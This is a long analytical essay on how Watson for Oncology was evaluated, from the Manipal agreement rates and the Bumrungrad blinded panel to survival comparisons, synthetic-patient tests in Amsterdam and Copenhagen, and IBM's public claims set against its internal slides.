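IBM promoted Watson for Oncology largely by reporting how often it agreed with doctors. The best-known figure came from Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru, India. In *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018) compared the system's advice with a tumour board's decisions on 638 breast cancers and found 93% agreement. The board had originally chosen Watson's recommended treatment in 46% of cases, although many readers would assume that the 93% figure measured how often it did so.

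### One group of patients, three agreement rates

The board made its decisions between 2014 and 2016. In 2016 the researchers entered the same cases into Watson and looked up the colour it gave to the treatment the board had chosen. Coiera picked out three agreement rates from the paper, which work out roughly like this:

| What counts as agreement | Rate | Patients, out of 638 |
|---|---|---|
| Watson marked the board's original choice green | 46% | 293 |
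| Watson marked it green or orange | 73% | 466 |
| Green or orange, after the board reconsidered the cases that had not matched | 93% | 593 |

The Manipal team first presented the study at a conference in San Antonio in December 2016, with a headline agreement rate of 90%. The ASCO Post's *SABCS 2016* also gives agreement of nearly 80% for cancers that had not spread to distant organs and 45% for those that had. Those two rates can't average 90%, and with the 514 localised and 124 metastatic patients listed in the conference abstract, they average about 73%. So the two lower figures almost certainly come from the original comparison, and the 90% from after the board had reconsidered.

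IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care* puts the 90% and the 45% side by side in the same way. It was written by Norden, the IBM executive who later criticised Watson's training in internal slides. Norden argued that "Watson wasn't wrong" about metastatic cancer, because the doctors had often overridden well-reasoned advice to suit a patient's circumstances. That may be true of many of these patients. But no result could count against Watson if agreement is taken as proof that it is right and every disagreement is put down to an unusual patient.

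### Reopening only the disagreements

The researchers had good reason to ask the board to reconsider, because some of its decisions were two years old by the time Watson gave its advice, and new drugs and guidelines had appeared since. The researchers sent back every case that had not matched, about 172, without showing the board Watson's advice. For about 127 of these patients, the board now chose a treatment that Watson marked green or orange.

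Coiera objected that the board never reconsidered the other 466 patients. If it had, it might have chosen different treatments for some of them that were not among Watson's acceptable options. Because the second review covered only disagreements, it could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Coiera therefore used the 73% rather than the 93%.

How much this matters depends on how many of the 466 matches a full review would have lost:

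| Share of the 466 matches lost | Agreement rate after a full review |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 20% | 78% |
| 27% | 73% |

In the study's defence, Watson used 2016 knowledge when it accepted those 466 treatments, so few of them can have been badly out of date, and the losses might have been small.

But a board can also change its mind because a case was a close call, even when nothing in medicine has changed. Suppose this board has a 73% chance of choosing something Watson accepts each time it considers a patient. It matches 73% of patients the first time. If it then reconsiders the remaining 27% from scratch, it matches 73% of those, which adds 20 points and brings the total to 93%. This equals the published figure, even though the example assumes no new drugs, guidelines or learning.

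Real boards are more consistent than this, and new treatments probably explain a good part of the rise. But the study can't support the claim in IBM's post that the rise proved Watson had "stayed up-to-speed with the science". The researchers could have tested that claim by sending back a random sample of the matching cases along with the others and counting how many of the matching ones changed.

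### Missing tumours, prepared data and IBM authors

Coiera complained that neither the abstract nor the results section mentions the four uncommon tumour types the study left out. A hospital that buys the system will still have patients with those tumours, and the 93% agreement rate doesn't apply to them.

The agreement rate doesn't describe Watson working alone, because two oncology trainees prepared the data. Researchers normally have two people code some of the same cases and report a kappa statistic, which measures how much the two agree beyond chance. The Manipal paper reports no kappa, so another hospital can't tell whether its own staff would enter the same facts and get the same advice.

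The human work also affects the claim that Watson was fast. The ASCO Post reports that Watson took a median of 40 seconds to capture and analyse a patient's data and make a recommendation, while the manual process took 20 minutes at first and about 12 with practice. The 40 seconds presumably does not include the time the trainees spent reading the file.

Four of the paper's eleven authors worked for IBM or had retired from it, and Manipal was a customer. One of the four, Norden, said in an internal presentation in June 2017, before the paper came out, that he doubted the system would improve care or save money. STAT reports that in one of his two presentations that summer, he described the agreement studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". STAT doesn't say which studies he had in mind, but the description fits the Manipal study well, because it counted second-choice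 treatments as matches, reviewed the mismatches a second time and set no minimum agreement rate for Watson to meet.

### Matching a list by luck

Doctors often have several reasonable options, so counting orange treatments isn't wrong in itself, but it makes a match much easier. Coiera could not tell from the paper how many orange treatments Watson usually listed.

Suppose a patient has six plausible treatments and a doctor picks one by rolling a die. The chance of a match depends only on how many of the six Watson accepts:

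| Treatments Watson accepts, out of six | Chance that a random choice matches |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 5 | 83% |

If a doctor chose among six treatments by rolling a die, and Watson marked one of them green and three orange, the choice would match Watson two-thirds of the time, counting either color as a match. If the doctor could roll once more after a miss, as Manipal's board in effect could, the rate would rise to 89%.

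A standard correction for luck takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that was possible above chance:

(observed rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate)

Suppose there were six possible treatments, one green and three orange. Corrected for chance, Manipal's 46% for green alone becomes (0.46 − 0.17) / 0.83, or about 0.35, and the 73% for green and orange together becomes (0.73 − 0.67) / 0.33, or about 0.19. So the higher rate could be the weaker evidence of real agreement. With a shorter orange list the 73% would look much better, which is why the paper needed to give the length of the list. Coiera suggested reporting how far down Watson's ranking the board's choice usually came, since a program that ranks the board's treatment second has done better than one that ranks it ninth.

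### Agreement without accuracy

Even perfect agreement would not show whether the treatment was good. Tupasela and Di Nucci, who studied a Watson pilot in Copenhagen, illustrated this with imagined cases. If Watson and the doctors both choose the best treatment, Watson only confirms what the doctors already knew. If both choose an inferior one, the agreement rate is just as high, the doctors feel reassured, and the developers conclude that the software works. If they disagree, either may be right, and the rate doesn't show which.

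The argument can be made exact. Suppose each patient has one best treatment. Watson picks it for a share a of patients, the doctors pick it for a share b, and the two pick the same treatment for a share c. Whenever they pick the same treatment they are both right or both wrong, so any difference between a and b has to come from the other patients:

|a − b| ≤ 1 − c

If Watson and the board chose the same treatment for 93% of patients, their success rates could differ by at most 7 percentage points. Both could be near 95%, or both near 40%. At Manipal, the board's original choice matched Watson's recommended treatment for only 46% of patients, so their success rates could have differed by up to 54 points. The 73% and 93% agreement rates can't be used in this calculation because they include treatments on Watson's orange list, which were not its top choice.

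The formula also shows when agreement is useful. If a hospital already has good evidence that its board chooses well, a program that nearly always makes the same choice must be nearly as good. That hospital has little to gain from the program, but one with no specialists might gain a lot.

IBM's publicity used both agreement and disagreement with doctors to promote Watson. The same Manipal group tested Watson on other cancers, and Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors* lists agreement rates of 96.4% for 112 lung cancers, 92.7% for 124 rectal cancers and 81% for 126 colon cancers. IBM's *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson*, another of Norden's posts, presents these results as helping to show that Watson agrees with expert physicians "in the vast majority of cases". Yet Business Insider reports that IBM was content with less than full agreement, since AI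 that always agreed with the doctors would add little.

A hospital can also raise its agreement rate by having the software changed. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* describes how surgeons in Shanghai reviewed their disagreements with Watson and sent IBM suggestions, such as to stop recommending chemotherapy after surgery for patients over 80. IBM adopted most of them, and agreement then rose in most treatment groups, though in three groups it fell again among the last 50 patients. Some of these changes may have improved the advice, but the rate would also have risen if the surgeons' suggestions had reflected a bad habit.

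Nan Chen, who managed the Watson programme at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, told STAT that doctors there had no great interest in hearing the system agree with them by repeating the guidance they had just taught it.

### A masked panel in Bangkok

Bumrungrad also ran a better test, in which Suwanvecho and colleagues asked a panel of experienced oncologists to judge its clinicians' decisions alongside Watson's advice, without knowing which was which. This test was better because it didn't assume that the clinicians' decisions were right.

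The patients had received treatment for breast, lung, colon or rectal cancer between January 2017 and July 2018, and their clinicians had not seen Watson's advice. Research staff paired each treatment with one that Watson marked green, which gave 313 pairs. Some patients contributed more than one pair because Watson had recommended more than one treatment for them. The staff set aside the 166 pairs in which the two treatments were identical. They coded the other 147, put them in random order and gave them to the panel. The panel discussed each pair and decided whether one, both or neither of the treatments was acceptable.

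| Cancer | Pairs | Watson's treatment unacceptable | Clinicians' treatment unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 126 | 36 | 33 |
| Lung | 88 | 24 | 9 |
| Colon | 70 | 11 | 3 |
| Rectal | 29 | 4 | 2 |
| All | 313 | 75 | 47 |

The panel rejected both treatments in 28 pairs, so those pairs count in both columns. It rejected only Watson's treatment in another 47 pairs and only the clinicians' in another 19. If the two had been equally good, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about one time in a thousand.

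Watson did better in the 32 pairs where the panel accepted both treatments but preferred one. The panel preferred Watson's 18 times and the clinicians' 14 times. For one patient with advanced lung cancer, it thought Watson's choice, osimertinib, was more effective than the gefitinib the patient had received.

Suwanvecho and colleagues concluded that in many cases the system had performed at the level of the hospital's experienced panel. They based this on the 219 pairs of treatments they classed as identical or acceptable on both sides, but the panel never saw the 166 identical pairs. It might well have rejected some of them, since it rejected both treatments in 28 of the pairs it did see, and for one patient with rectal cancer it found both out of date. Among the 147 pairs it judged, it rejected Watson's treatment 51% of the time and the clinicians' 32% of the time. Those rates exaggerate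 the failures because they leave out all the easy patients, but they show how the panel judged Watson's treatment when it differed from the clinicians'.

The panel defined "acceptable" as compliant with Bumrungrad's practice. The panel members weren't told where each treatment came from, but they worked at Bumrungrad and could still recognise a treatment that their hospital didn't normally use. The test therefore favoured the clinicians. If MSK's doctors had judged the same pairs by MSK's practice, Watson would probably have scored higher than the clinicians.

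Some of the rejections look medically sound by any standard. The panel thought cisplatin with etoposide too toxic for a 75-year-old with lung cancer, and it worried that bevacizumab would make another patient bleed. It also objected that the bevacizumab combination was less affordable than the treatment the patient had received, which is a reasonable concern in Bangkok but wouldn't matter equally everywhere.

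Two other features of the study favored Watson. The researchers included only patients for whom Watson's options were available in Thailand, which removed one of the most common reasons for disagreement in other countries. IBM also paid for the work, and several authors were IBM employees. Those employees deserve credit for publishing a result in which their company's product did worse.

### Did patients treated in line with the advice live longer?

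Survival seems a better test than anyone's opinion. In the gastric cancer study from Qingdao, Tian and colleagues followed 235 patients and found that those whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. They concluded that Watson "can help patients achieve a good prognosis".

The hospital's tumour board had chosen every treatment before doctors entered the cases into Watson, so Watson did not affect these patients' care. The study compares patients whose treatment Watson accepted with those whose treatment it did not, and boards have reasons for departing from the usual treatment.

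Patients in the matching group tended to have earlier disease. About 21% had stage I or II cancer, compared with 8% of the others. Tian and colleagues adjusted for stage, HER2 status and how abnormal the tumour cells looked, and the matching patients still died at 0.37 times the rate of the others. The abstract gives this ratio as 0.31, but the paper's table lists that as the unadjusted figure. Among patients with stage IV disease, the difference in survival was too small to rule out chance.

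Treatment alone is unlikely to explain an effect that large. Of the 107 patients whose treatment didn't match, 55 had received S-1 with oxaliplatin, which is closely equivalent to a combination on Watson's list. If the groups differed only in treatment, those 55 should have lived about 30 months, like the patients whose treatment matched. For the whole group to average 16.4 months, the other 52 would have had to live only about two months on average. This calculation is rough, because most of the patients were still alive when the study ended and its averages are estimates. But two months is not believable, so the groups must have differed in some other way.

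The patients whose treatment didn't match may have been sicker. Six of them had taken apatinib, which the researchers describe as a third-line treatment. Such treatments are usually given after two earlier ones have failed. More of the non-matching patients also had heart disease and heavy spread to the lymph nodes. But the matching patients were slightly older, and a few more of them were in poor general condition. With only four categories of stage, patients in the same category could also differ greatly in how sick they were.

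The Shanghai study of 250 colorectal patients found a similar gap. Half of the patients whose treatment didn't match Watson's advice had died by 29 months, while more than half of the others were still alive when the study ended. The non-matching group was only 9% of patients, or about 22 people. The researchers thought that older age and more complicated disease probably explained much of the difference. They also reported that their board avoided chemotherapy for patients over 80 while Watson recommended it, which could have put older patients in the non-matching group.

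In a hypothetical hospital, doctors give strong chemotherapy to 80 fit patients and a milder drug to 20 frail ones, while the program recommends strong chemotherapy for all 100. The fit patients live for three years on average and the frail ones for one, so patients whose treatment matched the program's recommendation live three times as long. That comparison is misleading because the gap could reflect the patients' fitness rather than the quality of the program's advice. Following the program for everyone might have killed the frail patients sooner.

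### Whose decisions did the advice change?

Advice can improve care only if it changes what doctors do. Coiera wanted to know how often doctors who saw Watson's advice changed their minds, and how many patients Watson would have to assess for one to benefit.

The Manipal group took up the first of these questions in *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, presented in 2019. According to COCIR, a European trade association for medical technology companies, the tumour board made a decision on each patient, then saw Watson's recommendation and supporting evidence and decided whether to revise it. Fierce Healthcare's *IBM Watson Health touts recent studies showing AI improves how physicians treat* reports that the board changed its decision in 13.6% of cases, or 136 patients with breast, lung or colorectal cancer. It did so because of more recent evidence on newer treatments in 55% of the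 changes, a more personalised alternative in 30%, and new insights from patient data and clinical experience in 15%.

This is better evidence than an agreement rate, because an expert board read the advice and sometimes preferred it. But the board was explaining its own changes, and no outside panel compared the old decisions with the new ones. The board also didn't reconsider a separate group of cases without Watson's help. In the earlier Manipal study, the board saw no advice and still changed most of the decisions it reopened. Those cases were older, so a fair comparison would need a board to reconsider recent cases without advice.

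Other experts changed fewer decisions. Suwanvecho and colleagues cite a study of high-risk breast cancer in which a tumour board changed 5% of its decisions because of Watson's advice, which raised adherence to guidelines from 89% to 97%. The adherence figures presumably cover only some of the patients, since changing 5% of decisions can't raise the overall rate by eight points.

The effect was much larger among doctors who didn't specialise in the disease. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* used the records of 88 postmenopausal women with breast cancer at a hospital in Hackensack, New Jersey. Three breast specialists and ten oncologists who treated other cancers chose treatments for a selection of these women, then saw the advice and chose again. Each answer counts as a match here if Watson marked the treatment green or orange:

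| Doctors | Answers | Matched before the advice | Matched after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast specialists | 78 | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Other oncologists | 339 | 75.5% | 95.3% |

The study measured agreement with Watson but describes the second row as an improvement in treatment decisions. Doctors who followed Watson's advice would therefore have counted as improving, whether or not the advice was good. The other oncologists ended up agreeing with Watson more often than the breast specialists did. If the specialists are the standard, some of the others must have accepted advice that a specialist would have rejected.

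One such case might have been an 85-year-old woman with stage III cancer. Watson recommended hormone treatment, while all three breast specialists in the study chose chemotherapy. A doctor who followed Watson would have moved away from the specialists' choice, and the study would have counted this as a success.

The other oncologists changed about 133 of their 339 answers, but the number of treatments Watson marked red fell by only 67. So perhaps half of the changes were between treatments that Watson already accepted. In those cases the advice mainly moved doctors towards MSK's order of preference. The one specialist who had worked at MSK chose Watson's green treatment 84% of the time, compared with 75% for her colleagues, but with so few doctors the difference could be luck.

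Even so, the advice probably helped. Across a larger set of 223 answers, the specialists chose a green or orange treatment 88% of the time, so a doctor who moves towards Watson will usually move towards the specialists too. The researchers already had the specialists' answers and could have measured directly whether doctors moved towards them.

They would also have needed to separate Watson's effect from that of the product's other half, which showed data from Cota, the patient-records company. Those data covered how doctors had treated similar women and how many had survived for one and three years. A doctor may have changed an answer because of those figures. Several of the study's authors worked for Cota or IBM, including Norden, who had by then moved to Cota.

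The same circular reasoning affects the study's use of Cota's database. For 17 of the 88 women, Watson marked red the treatment that similar patients across the country most often received. The researchers took this as a sign that American oncologists needed decision support. It could equally mean that Watson departed from usual American practice in those cases.

Studies of other programs avoid some of this trouble by using a standard that anyone can read. Oehring and colleagues list a French test of OncoDoc2, a breast cancer system based on guidelines, in which agreement between the system and staff meetings rose from 72.9% to 93.4% when the meetings used it. This agreement rate also measures conformity to a standard, but a critic can look up the guidelines and dispute them, whereas MSK's preferences exist only in the training cases.

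### A hospital with no cancer specialists

The best argument for sharing one hospital's expertise comes from UB Songdo, the Mongolian hospital with no oncologists. Its agreement rate of nearly 100% is among the highest anywhere, but only because its doctors did what the system suggested, so an agreement study there would be meaningless.

Chen, the manager at Bumrungrad, told STAT that patients at the Ulaanbaatar hospital were now getting top-level expertise. His company was the hospital's majority owner, so he was not a neutral source. According to Scientific American, Bumrungrad had also added local treatments to MSK's system, and its oncologists followed Japanese guidelines for gastric cancer. Patients in Ulaanbaatar were therefore getting advice that mixed the preferences of doctors in New York and Bangkok.

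Chen is probably right that they were better off. The panel at Bumrungrad rejected about 24% of Watson's treatments and 15% of its own clinicians', but UB Songdo's alternative to Watson was a generalist, not one of Bumrungrad's clinicians. At Hackensack, oncologists treating cancers outside their field chose a treatment that Watson marked red for about a quarter of women, and a doctor with no cancer training would surely do worse. Advice based on one famous hospital's habits is safer than a guess when a patient has no other choice.

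Other supporters made the same case with less evidence. A qualitative study from Mexico City, mentioned in Becker's Hospital Review's *Can AI improve cancer care in remote areas?*, concluded that Watson would be "particularly beneficial" to remote clinics without subspecialists. The Manipal paper also recommended it for centres with few breast cancer experts. Coiera replied that the paper's evidence didn't yet support this, because it didn't cover how agreement affects doctors' decisions or how changed decisions affect patients.

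A hospital without specialists also lacks the safeguards that the better-equipped ones had. At Manipal, oncology trainees prepared the data, and at Bumrungrad, nurses entered it and a qualified oncologist checked it. If a generalist misjudges the stage of a tumour, the system will give advice for the wrong stage, and nobody else at the hospital is likely to notice. Bumrungrad's panel objected when the system suggested cisplatin and etoposide for a 75-year-old, but a hospital without specialists is unlikely to have anyone who would.

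The owners could have reduced this risk cheaply by having Bumrungrad oncologists who knew the system review a sample of UB Songdo's patients each month, checking both the data entered and the treatment given. Their corrections would also have shown how often the advice was wrong for Mongolian patients. Chen mentioned no such review and gave no figures for survival or side effects.

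## How can an outsider test whose practice a system follows?

An outsider who can't see a system's training cases can still choose which patients to ask it about. Lotte Keikes and colleagues in Amsterdam did this with Watson for Oncology in *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*. They invented patients to cover one part of a guideline, entered them into Watson and compared its advice with the Dutch and American guidelines. MSK's doctors had also invented patients, but they used them to train Watson.

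Most earlier tests had used a hospital's own patients. Keikes and colleagues objected that such a sample contains many common cases and may contain none of the unusual ones, which doctors most want advice about. With invented patients, a tester can include unusual cases and can also change one fact at a time. If the advice changes when the tester raises a patient's age from 60 to 75 and changes nothing else, age must have caused the difference.

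### Building 190 patients

The test covered chemotherapy after surgery for colon cancer that had not spread to distant organs. The Dutch guideline advises against chemotherapy in stage I, when the tumour is still small, and recommends it for most patients in stage III, when cancer has reached the lymph nodes. In stage II, the guideline allows chemotherapy only if the tumour has a high-risk feature, such as very abnormal cells, and lacks a DNA-repair fault called microsatellite instability.

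The researchers worked in this order:

1. They went through Oncoguide, the flowchart version of the Dutch guidelines, and listed every fact that could change the recommendation. They found nine such "decision points".
2. They added five facts that Watson's entry form required and the Dutch guideline did not mention, which made 14.
3. They kept three of the 14 fixed and varied the rest, using ages 45, 60 and 75. This gave 190 different patients: 8 in stage I, 110 in stage II and 72 in stage III.
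4. They typed each patient into Watson and saved its advice. The first took ten minutes, but after 20 patients they needed only about a minute and a half each.
5. They compared Watson's rating of six options with the guideline's. The options were five kinds of chemotherapy and surveillance, which means regular check-ups without chemotherapy.

At that speed, the typing for the whole test takes about five hours, so a hospital could easily do it before buying the system. The 190 patients don't cover every possible combination of facts, though, since eleven facts with only two values each would give 2,048.

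A system's entry form can give a tester a clue to whose practice the system follows, before the tester sees any of its advice. Dutch doctors count a stage II cancer as high-risk if the surgeon removed fewer than 10 lymph nodes for examination. The American NCCN guideline sets the minimum at 12, and so did Watson's form. The form also had entries for cancer around the nerves and at the edges of the removed tissue, which are high-risk features in the American guideline but not in the Dutch one.

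### Scoring one patient

For each treatment, the researchers gave 2 points if Watson and the guideline rated it the same or neither mentioned it. They gave 1 point if one recommended the treatment and the other listed it for consideration. They subtracted 1 point if one listed it for consideration and the other advised against it, and 2 points if one recommended it and the other advised against it. A treatment that only one of them mentioned scored zero. A patient's total could range from −12 to +12.

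They also added a red flag when Watson recommended a chemotherapy the guideline advised against, and an orange flag when Watson listed one for consideration. A patient with both flags counted only as red.

One of the two patients Keikes and colleagues show in full is 75 and has serious kidney disease and a stage II cancer whose cells look very abnormal. For such high-risk patients, the Dutch guideline allows chemotherapy only in combinations that contain oxaliplatin. The kidney disease presumably ruled those out, which leaves surveillance.

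| Treatment | Dutch guideline | Watson | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capecitabine | Not recommended | Not recommended | +2 |
| Fluorouracil | Not recommended | Recommended | −2 (red flag) |
| CAPOX (capecitabine, oxaliplatin) | Not recommended | Not recommended | +2 |
| FOLFOX (fluorouracil, oxaliplatin) | Not recommended | Not recommended | +2 |
| FLOX (fluorouracil, oxaliplatin) | Not recommended | For consideration | −1 (orange flag) |
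| Surveillance | Recommended | For consideration | +1 |
| Total | | | +4 |

The total is fairly high because Watson and the guideline both rejected three treatments, which earned 6 points, but they differed on whether this patient should have chemotherapy at all. The other published patient, a 75-year-old in stage III, also scores +4. For that patient, Watson and the guideline both favoured chemotherapy and differed only on which kind, so there was no flag. The flags therefore show a difference between the two cases that is lost in the total.

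An ordinary agreement study would have missed the problem. A Dutch doctor following the guideline would have put the first patient under surveillance. Watson listed surveillance for consideration, so most of the earlier studies would have counted this as a match.

The table also shows that Watson advised against FOLFOX but listed FLOX as an option to consider, although both combine fluorouracil with oxaliplatin. The two regimens differ in how doctors give the fluorouracil, which could justify different ratings, but a doctor using the system would want to know the reason.

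### The results against two guidelines

| | Dutch guideline | NCCN guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Red flag | 69 (36%) | 0 |
| Orange flag only | 96 (51%) | 0 |
| No flag | 25 (13%) | 190 (100%) |
| Median score | +3 | +5 |
| Patients with the lowest score, −4 | 6 | 9 |
| Patients with the highest score, +12 | 17 | 24 |

Watson's advice clearly matched the American guideline better than the Dutch one. Keikes and colleagues concluded that differences between the guidelines explained at least part of the disagreement, and that Watson needed to be adapted before Dutch hospitals used it.

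The zero in the American column is less impressive than it looks because the NCCN guideline accepts so many treatments. For stage III, it lists all five kinds of chemotherapy in the test, so no recommendation Watson made for those 72 patients could have been flagged. The same is true of high-risk stage II, which probably includes most of the 110 stage II patients, since one bad feature is enough to qualify. A program that picked at random from the five kinds of chemotherapy would also have avoided a flag for all of these patients.

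The percentages also describe a list of invented patients, and real clinics have a different mix. Stage II made up 58% of the list because the guideline has many branches for that stage. If Watson conflicts with the guideline mostly on rare combinations of features, far fewer than 36% of Dutch patients would receive red-flag advice.

The Dutch guideline was from 2014 and the American one from 2017, so some of the disagreement could reflect newer evidence. The researchers did not try to judge which advice was better. A third guideline would have helped to show whether Watson's advice was unusually close to American practice or the Dutch guideline was unusually strict. The researchers cite a Korean study with 85% agreement on colon cancer treatment after surgery, and suggest that Korean guidelines may be closer to American ones. But that study used real patients and counted orange treatments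 as matches, so its figure isn't comparable with theirs.

### Thirty-one patients in Copenhagen

Rigshospitalet, Denmark's leading hospital, ran a smaller test in 2017. Its oncologists gave Watson 31 virtual patients and compared its advice with the treatments they would use themselves. About a third of the recommendations matched, a third partly matched, and a third differed seriously.

The Copenhagen Post's *Computer system could kill rather than cure, doctors warn* (2017) calls at least a third of the suggested treatments "completely wrong", a stronger claim than "different". At least some of the advice does seem to have been wrong. Leif Panduro Jensen, who headed the hospital's cancer centre, said Watson had suggested drugs that a patient should never have again because they would be fatal. National habits can't explain that. Either the system didn't know about something in the patient's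 history or it failed to take it into account.

The Danish doctors blamed the rest on the American training. Jensen had complained about the weight given to American studies, and one doctor involved in the test went further, saying that Americans treated as important some studies that Europeans discard completely. The doctors trusted Nordic research more because Nordic countries keep cancer registries that cover the whole population. These registries include the poor, the old and the frail, whom many trials leave out, but they are open to confounding by indication, so the Danish ranking of the evidence was partly a local preference too.

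Jensen's team suggested that IBM give Watson continuous access to the newest European methods and then repeat the test. If agreement had then risen from a third to most of the patients, the Danes would have known that the missing European knowledge was the main problem. Jensen told The Copenhagen Post that the idea "didn't seem to fit in with their development plans at the time". The hospital decided not to buy the system, and Di Nucci and colleagues give poor agreement as part of the reason.

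This test is weaker evidence than the one in Amsterdam. It had 31 patients instead of 190, the hospital did not publish it as a study, and the standard was its own doctors' practice, which a critic abroad can't look up. Still, the two tests support the same conclusion.

### American practice or one hospital's?

IBM's internal slides seem to contradict the Amsterdam result. According to STAT, the slides stated that MSK's recommendations departed from the NCCN guidelines and sometimes reflected an "unconventional interpretation of evidence". Yet Keikes and colleagues found that Watson favoured no chemotherapy that the NCCN guideline advised against.

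The slides and the Amsterdam test can both be right, because the slides discussed a product that covered many cancers, while the test covered one decision about one cancer. The researchers picked that decision because the Dutch guideline on it was clear. Researchers have studied chemotherapy after colon surgery in many large trials, so MSK's doctors had less need to rely on their own habits than in the bladder cancer session, where some decisions had no randomised trial to support them. The large Chinese breast cancer study and a Korean colorectal one did find that some of Watson's advice differed from the NCCN guidelines.

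The NCCN guideline permits so many treatments that checking a system against it can also miss a hospital's preferences. For high-risk stage II colon cancer, it accepts all five kinds of chemotherapy, a clinical trial or observation alone. Suppose one American hospital gives FOLFOX to every such patient and another gives chemotherapy to none. A program trained at either hospital would pass the Amsterdam test. So the test could show that Watson stayed within American guidelines, but not whether its choices among the permitted treatments were typical of American hospitals or peculiar to MSK.

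The scores suggest that Watson was more selective than the NCCN guideline. Nine patients scored −4 against the guideline without a flag. Surveillance can account for at most 2 of those lost points. The rest must come from chemotherapy that the guideline allowed but Watson advised against, because a flag would have marked any disagreement in the opposite direction.

Watson rejected CAPOX for both of the patients Keikes and colleagues show in full. This could reflect MSK's preference, but the patients' age is a more ordinary explanation. Both were 75, and the Dutch and American guidelines question the benefit of oxaliplatin after the age of 70, so many doctors outside MSK would share that caution.

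### A test that could tell them apart

To separate the two explanations, a tester needs patients for whom they predict different advice, which means cases that are contested among American hospitals.

Putora, Panje and colleagues (2014), in *Objective consensus from decision trees*, developed a way to find such cases. They collected treatment recommendations for prostate cancer from 16 radiotherapy centres and turned each centre's policy into a decision tree. The trees showed what each centre would recommend for every combination of patient facts, and which recommendation was most common. *Applied Swarm-based medicine* reports a similar comparison of 24 Swiss centres. They differed over the radiation dose and the length of hormone treatment, and no combination of the two had majority support for any type of patient. A program trained at one of those centres would very likely give advice that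 most of the others would not.

The tester would next send the contested cases to several groups of doctors. One group should come from MSK but have taken no part in training the system. Others should come from several other American hospitals and from abroad. A foreign hospital that follows American guidelines would be especially useful, and Scientific American quotes a doctor in Taipei who said that Taiwan follows them. One hospital can't represent a whole country. The 11 Dutch lung cancer boards studied by Hoeijmakers and colleagues often disagreed, even though they worked under national guidelines that aim for uniform treatment.

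The German sarcoma study is a good model for collecting the answers. Roohani and colleagues asked each tumour board to treat the cases as requests for a second opinion, and did not reveal what other boards had recommended. They also asked for each board's best alternative, which a tester could compare with Watson's orange list. Everyone answering should assume the same available drugs and insurance coverage, so that a drug left out for lack of access isn't mistaken for one rejected on medical grounds.

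With invented figures for 100 contested cases, the two explanations might predict these numbers of matches:

| If the system follows | MSK doctors | Other American hospitals, on average | European hospitals, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General American practice | 60 | 60 | 35 |
| MSK's own practice | 90 | 60 | 35 |

The two explanations differ only in the MSK column. The Dutch and Danish tests compared Watson with European practice, where both explanations predict the same result, so those tests could not show which one is right.

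The most informative cases are those where MSK's usual choice differs from the usual choice elsewhere in America. Suppose that in 40 such cases the system recommends MSK's choice 28 times and the other choice 12 times. If it were equally likely to recommend either, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 60. A few dozen well-chosen cases could therefore reveal a strong institutional preference, though detecting a weak one would take more.

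Such a test would show whose practice the system follows, but not whether that practice is good. Di Nucci and colleagues point out that cancer treatment has no independent gold standard, unlike a diagnosis that a reliable test can confirm. They suggest that the best available sign of a superior system would be that experts who examine its evidence often concede that its advice is better. A tester could check for this in a second round, by showing the doctors the system's choice and its supporting studies after they have given their own answers.

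### Software that changes between tests

A test result applies to one version of the software. The Amsterdam team used Watson 17.3, while Yao and colleagues used version 19.2 in their lung cancer study in Beijing. Many other studies don't give a version number. If two hospitals report different agreement rates and neither recorded the version, a reader can't tell whether the doctors differed or the software had changed.

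Keikes and colleagues proposed keeping a fixed set of invented patients and running them through the system regularly. Since the patients stay the same, any change in the advice must come from the software, and the hospital can warn its doctors. The tester should keep some of the patients secret, because a company that has the whole set could tune its product to pass. The doctors would also need to give their answers for the same patients again from time to time, since their practice changes.

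Another weakness of invented patients is that their records are tidier than real ones. All 190 in the Amsterdam test were fully active, and none had an ambiguous scan or a missing result. A system could handle all of them well and still do badly with a real file. The tester should also count the patients for whom the system declines to answer, because leaving them out makes the system look more widely useful than it is.

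IBM has withdrawn Watson for Oncology, so hospitals can no longer get its advice on new patients. But the Amsterdam team saved Watson's advice for all 190 of its patients. If those files still exist, researchers could ask doctors at MSK and other American hospitals how they would have treated the same patients in 2017, and see whose choices the advice most resembles.

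## What did the vendor and the hospital claim, and what did internal documents show?

Unless a hospital tested Watson for Oncology itself, as the Dutch and Danish doctors did, it had to rely on what IBM and MSK said about the product. Some of that was wrong, and IBM's managers had reason to know it. Andrew Norden, IBM's deputy chief health officer, criticised the product in two slide presentations, on 26 June and 27 July 2017. STAT obtained parts of both and published them a year later.

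Most of the statements in this table come from STAT's two investigations. IBM published the fact sheet online on 5 September 2017 in response to the first, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM publishes ‘Get the Facts’ webpage after STAT investigation*.

| Date | What IBM said in public | The record |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2017 | Product page: Watson compares patients with "thousands of historical cases" | The slides described the cases as invented by MSK's doctors |
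| June 2017 | Deborah DiSanzo, head of Watson Health: doctors would "revolt" if she took it away | A doctor at a Florida customer told IBM the hospital couldn't use it for most cases |
| June 2017 | Blog post: Watson agrees with experts "in the vast majority of cases" | The post's own figures ran from 49% to 96% |
| Reported September 2017 | Sales representative: Watson can identify "even new approaches" to cancer care | Watson sorted treatments as MSK's doctors had taught it to |
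| 5 September 2017 | Fact sheet: "no question" that Watson has a positive impact | IBM had completed no study of its effect on patients |
| About May 2018 | John Kelly, senior vice president: Watson "has ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results" | The training did not use patients' results |

### The historical cases

The product page may have had the number of cases right. Norden's slides gave between 106 and 635 cases for each of eight cancers, so the total was between about 1,400 and 4,600. But the word "historical" is misleading, because a hospital manager would take it to mean that Watson looked up how similar patients had fared at MSK.

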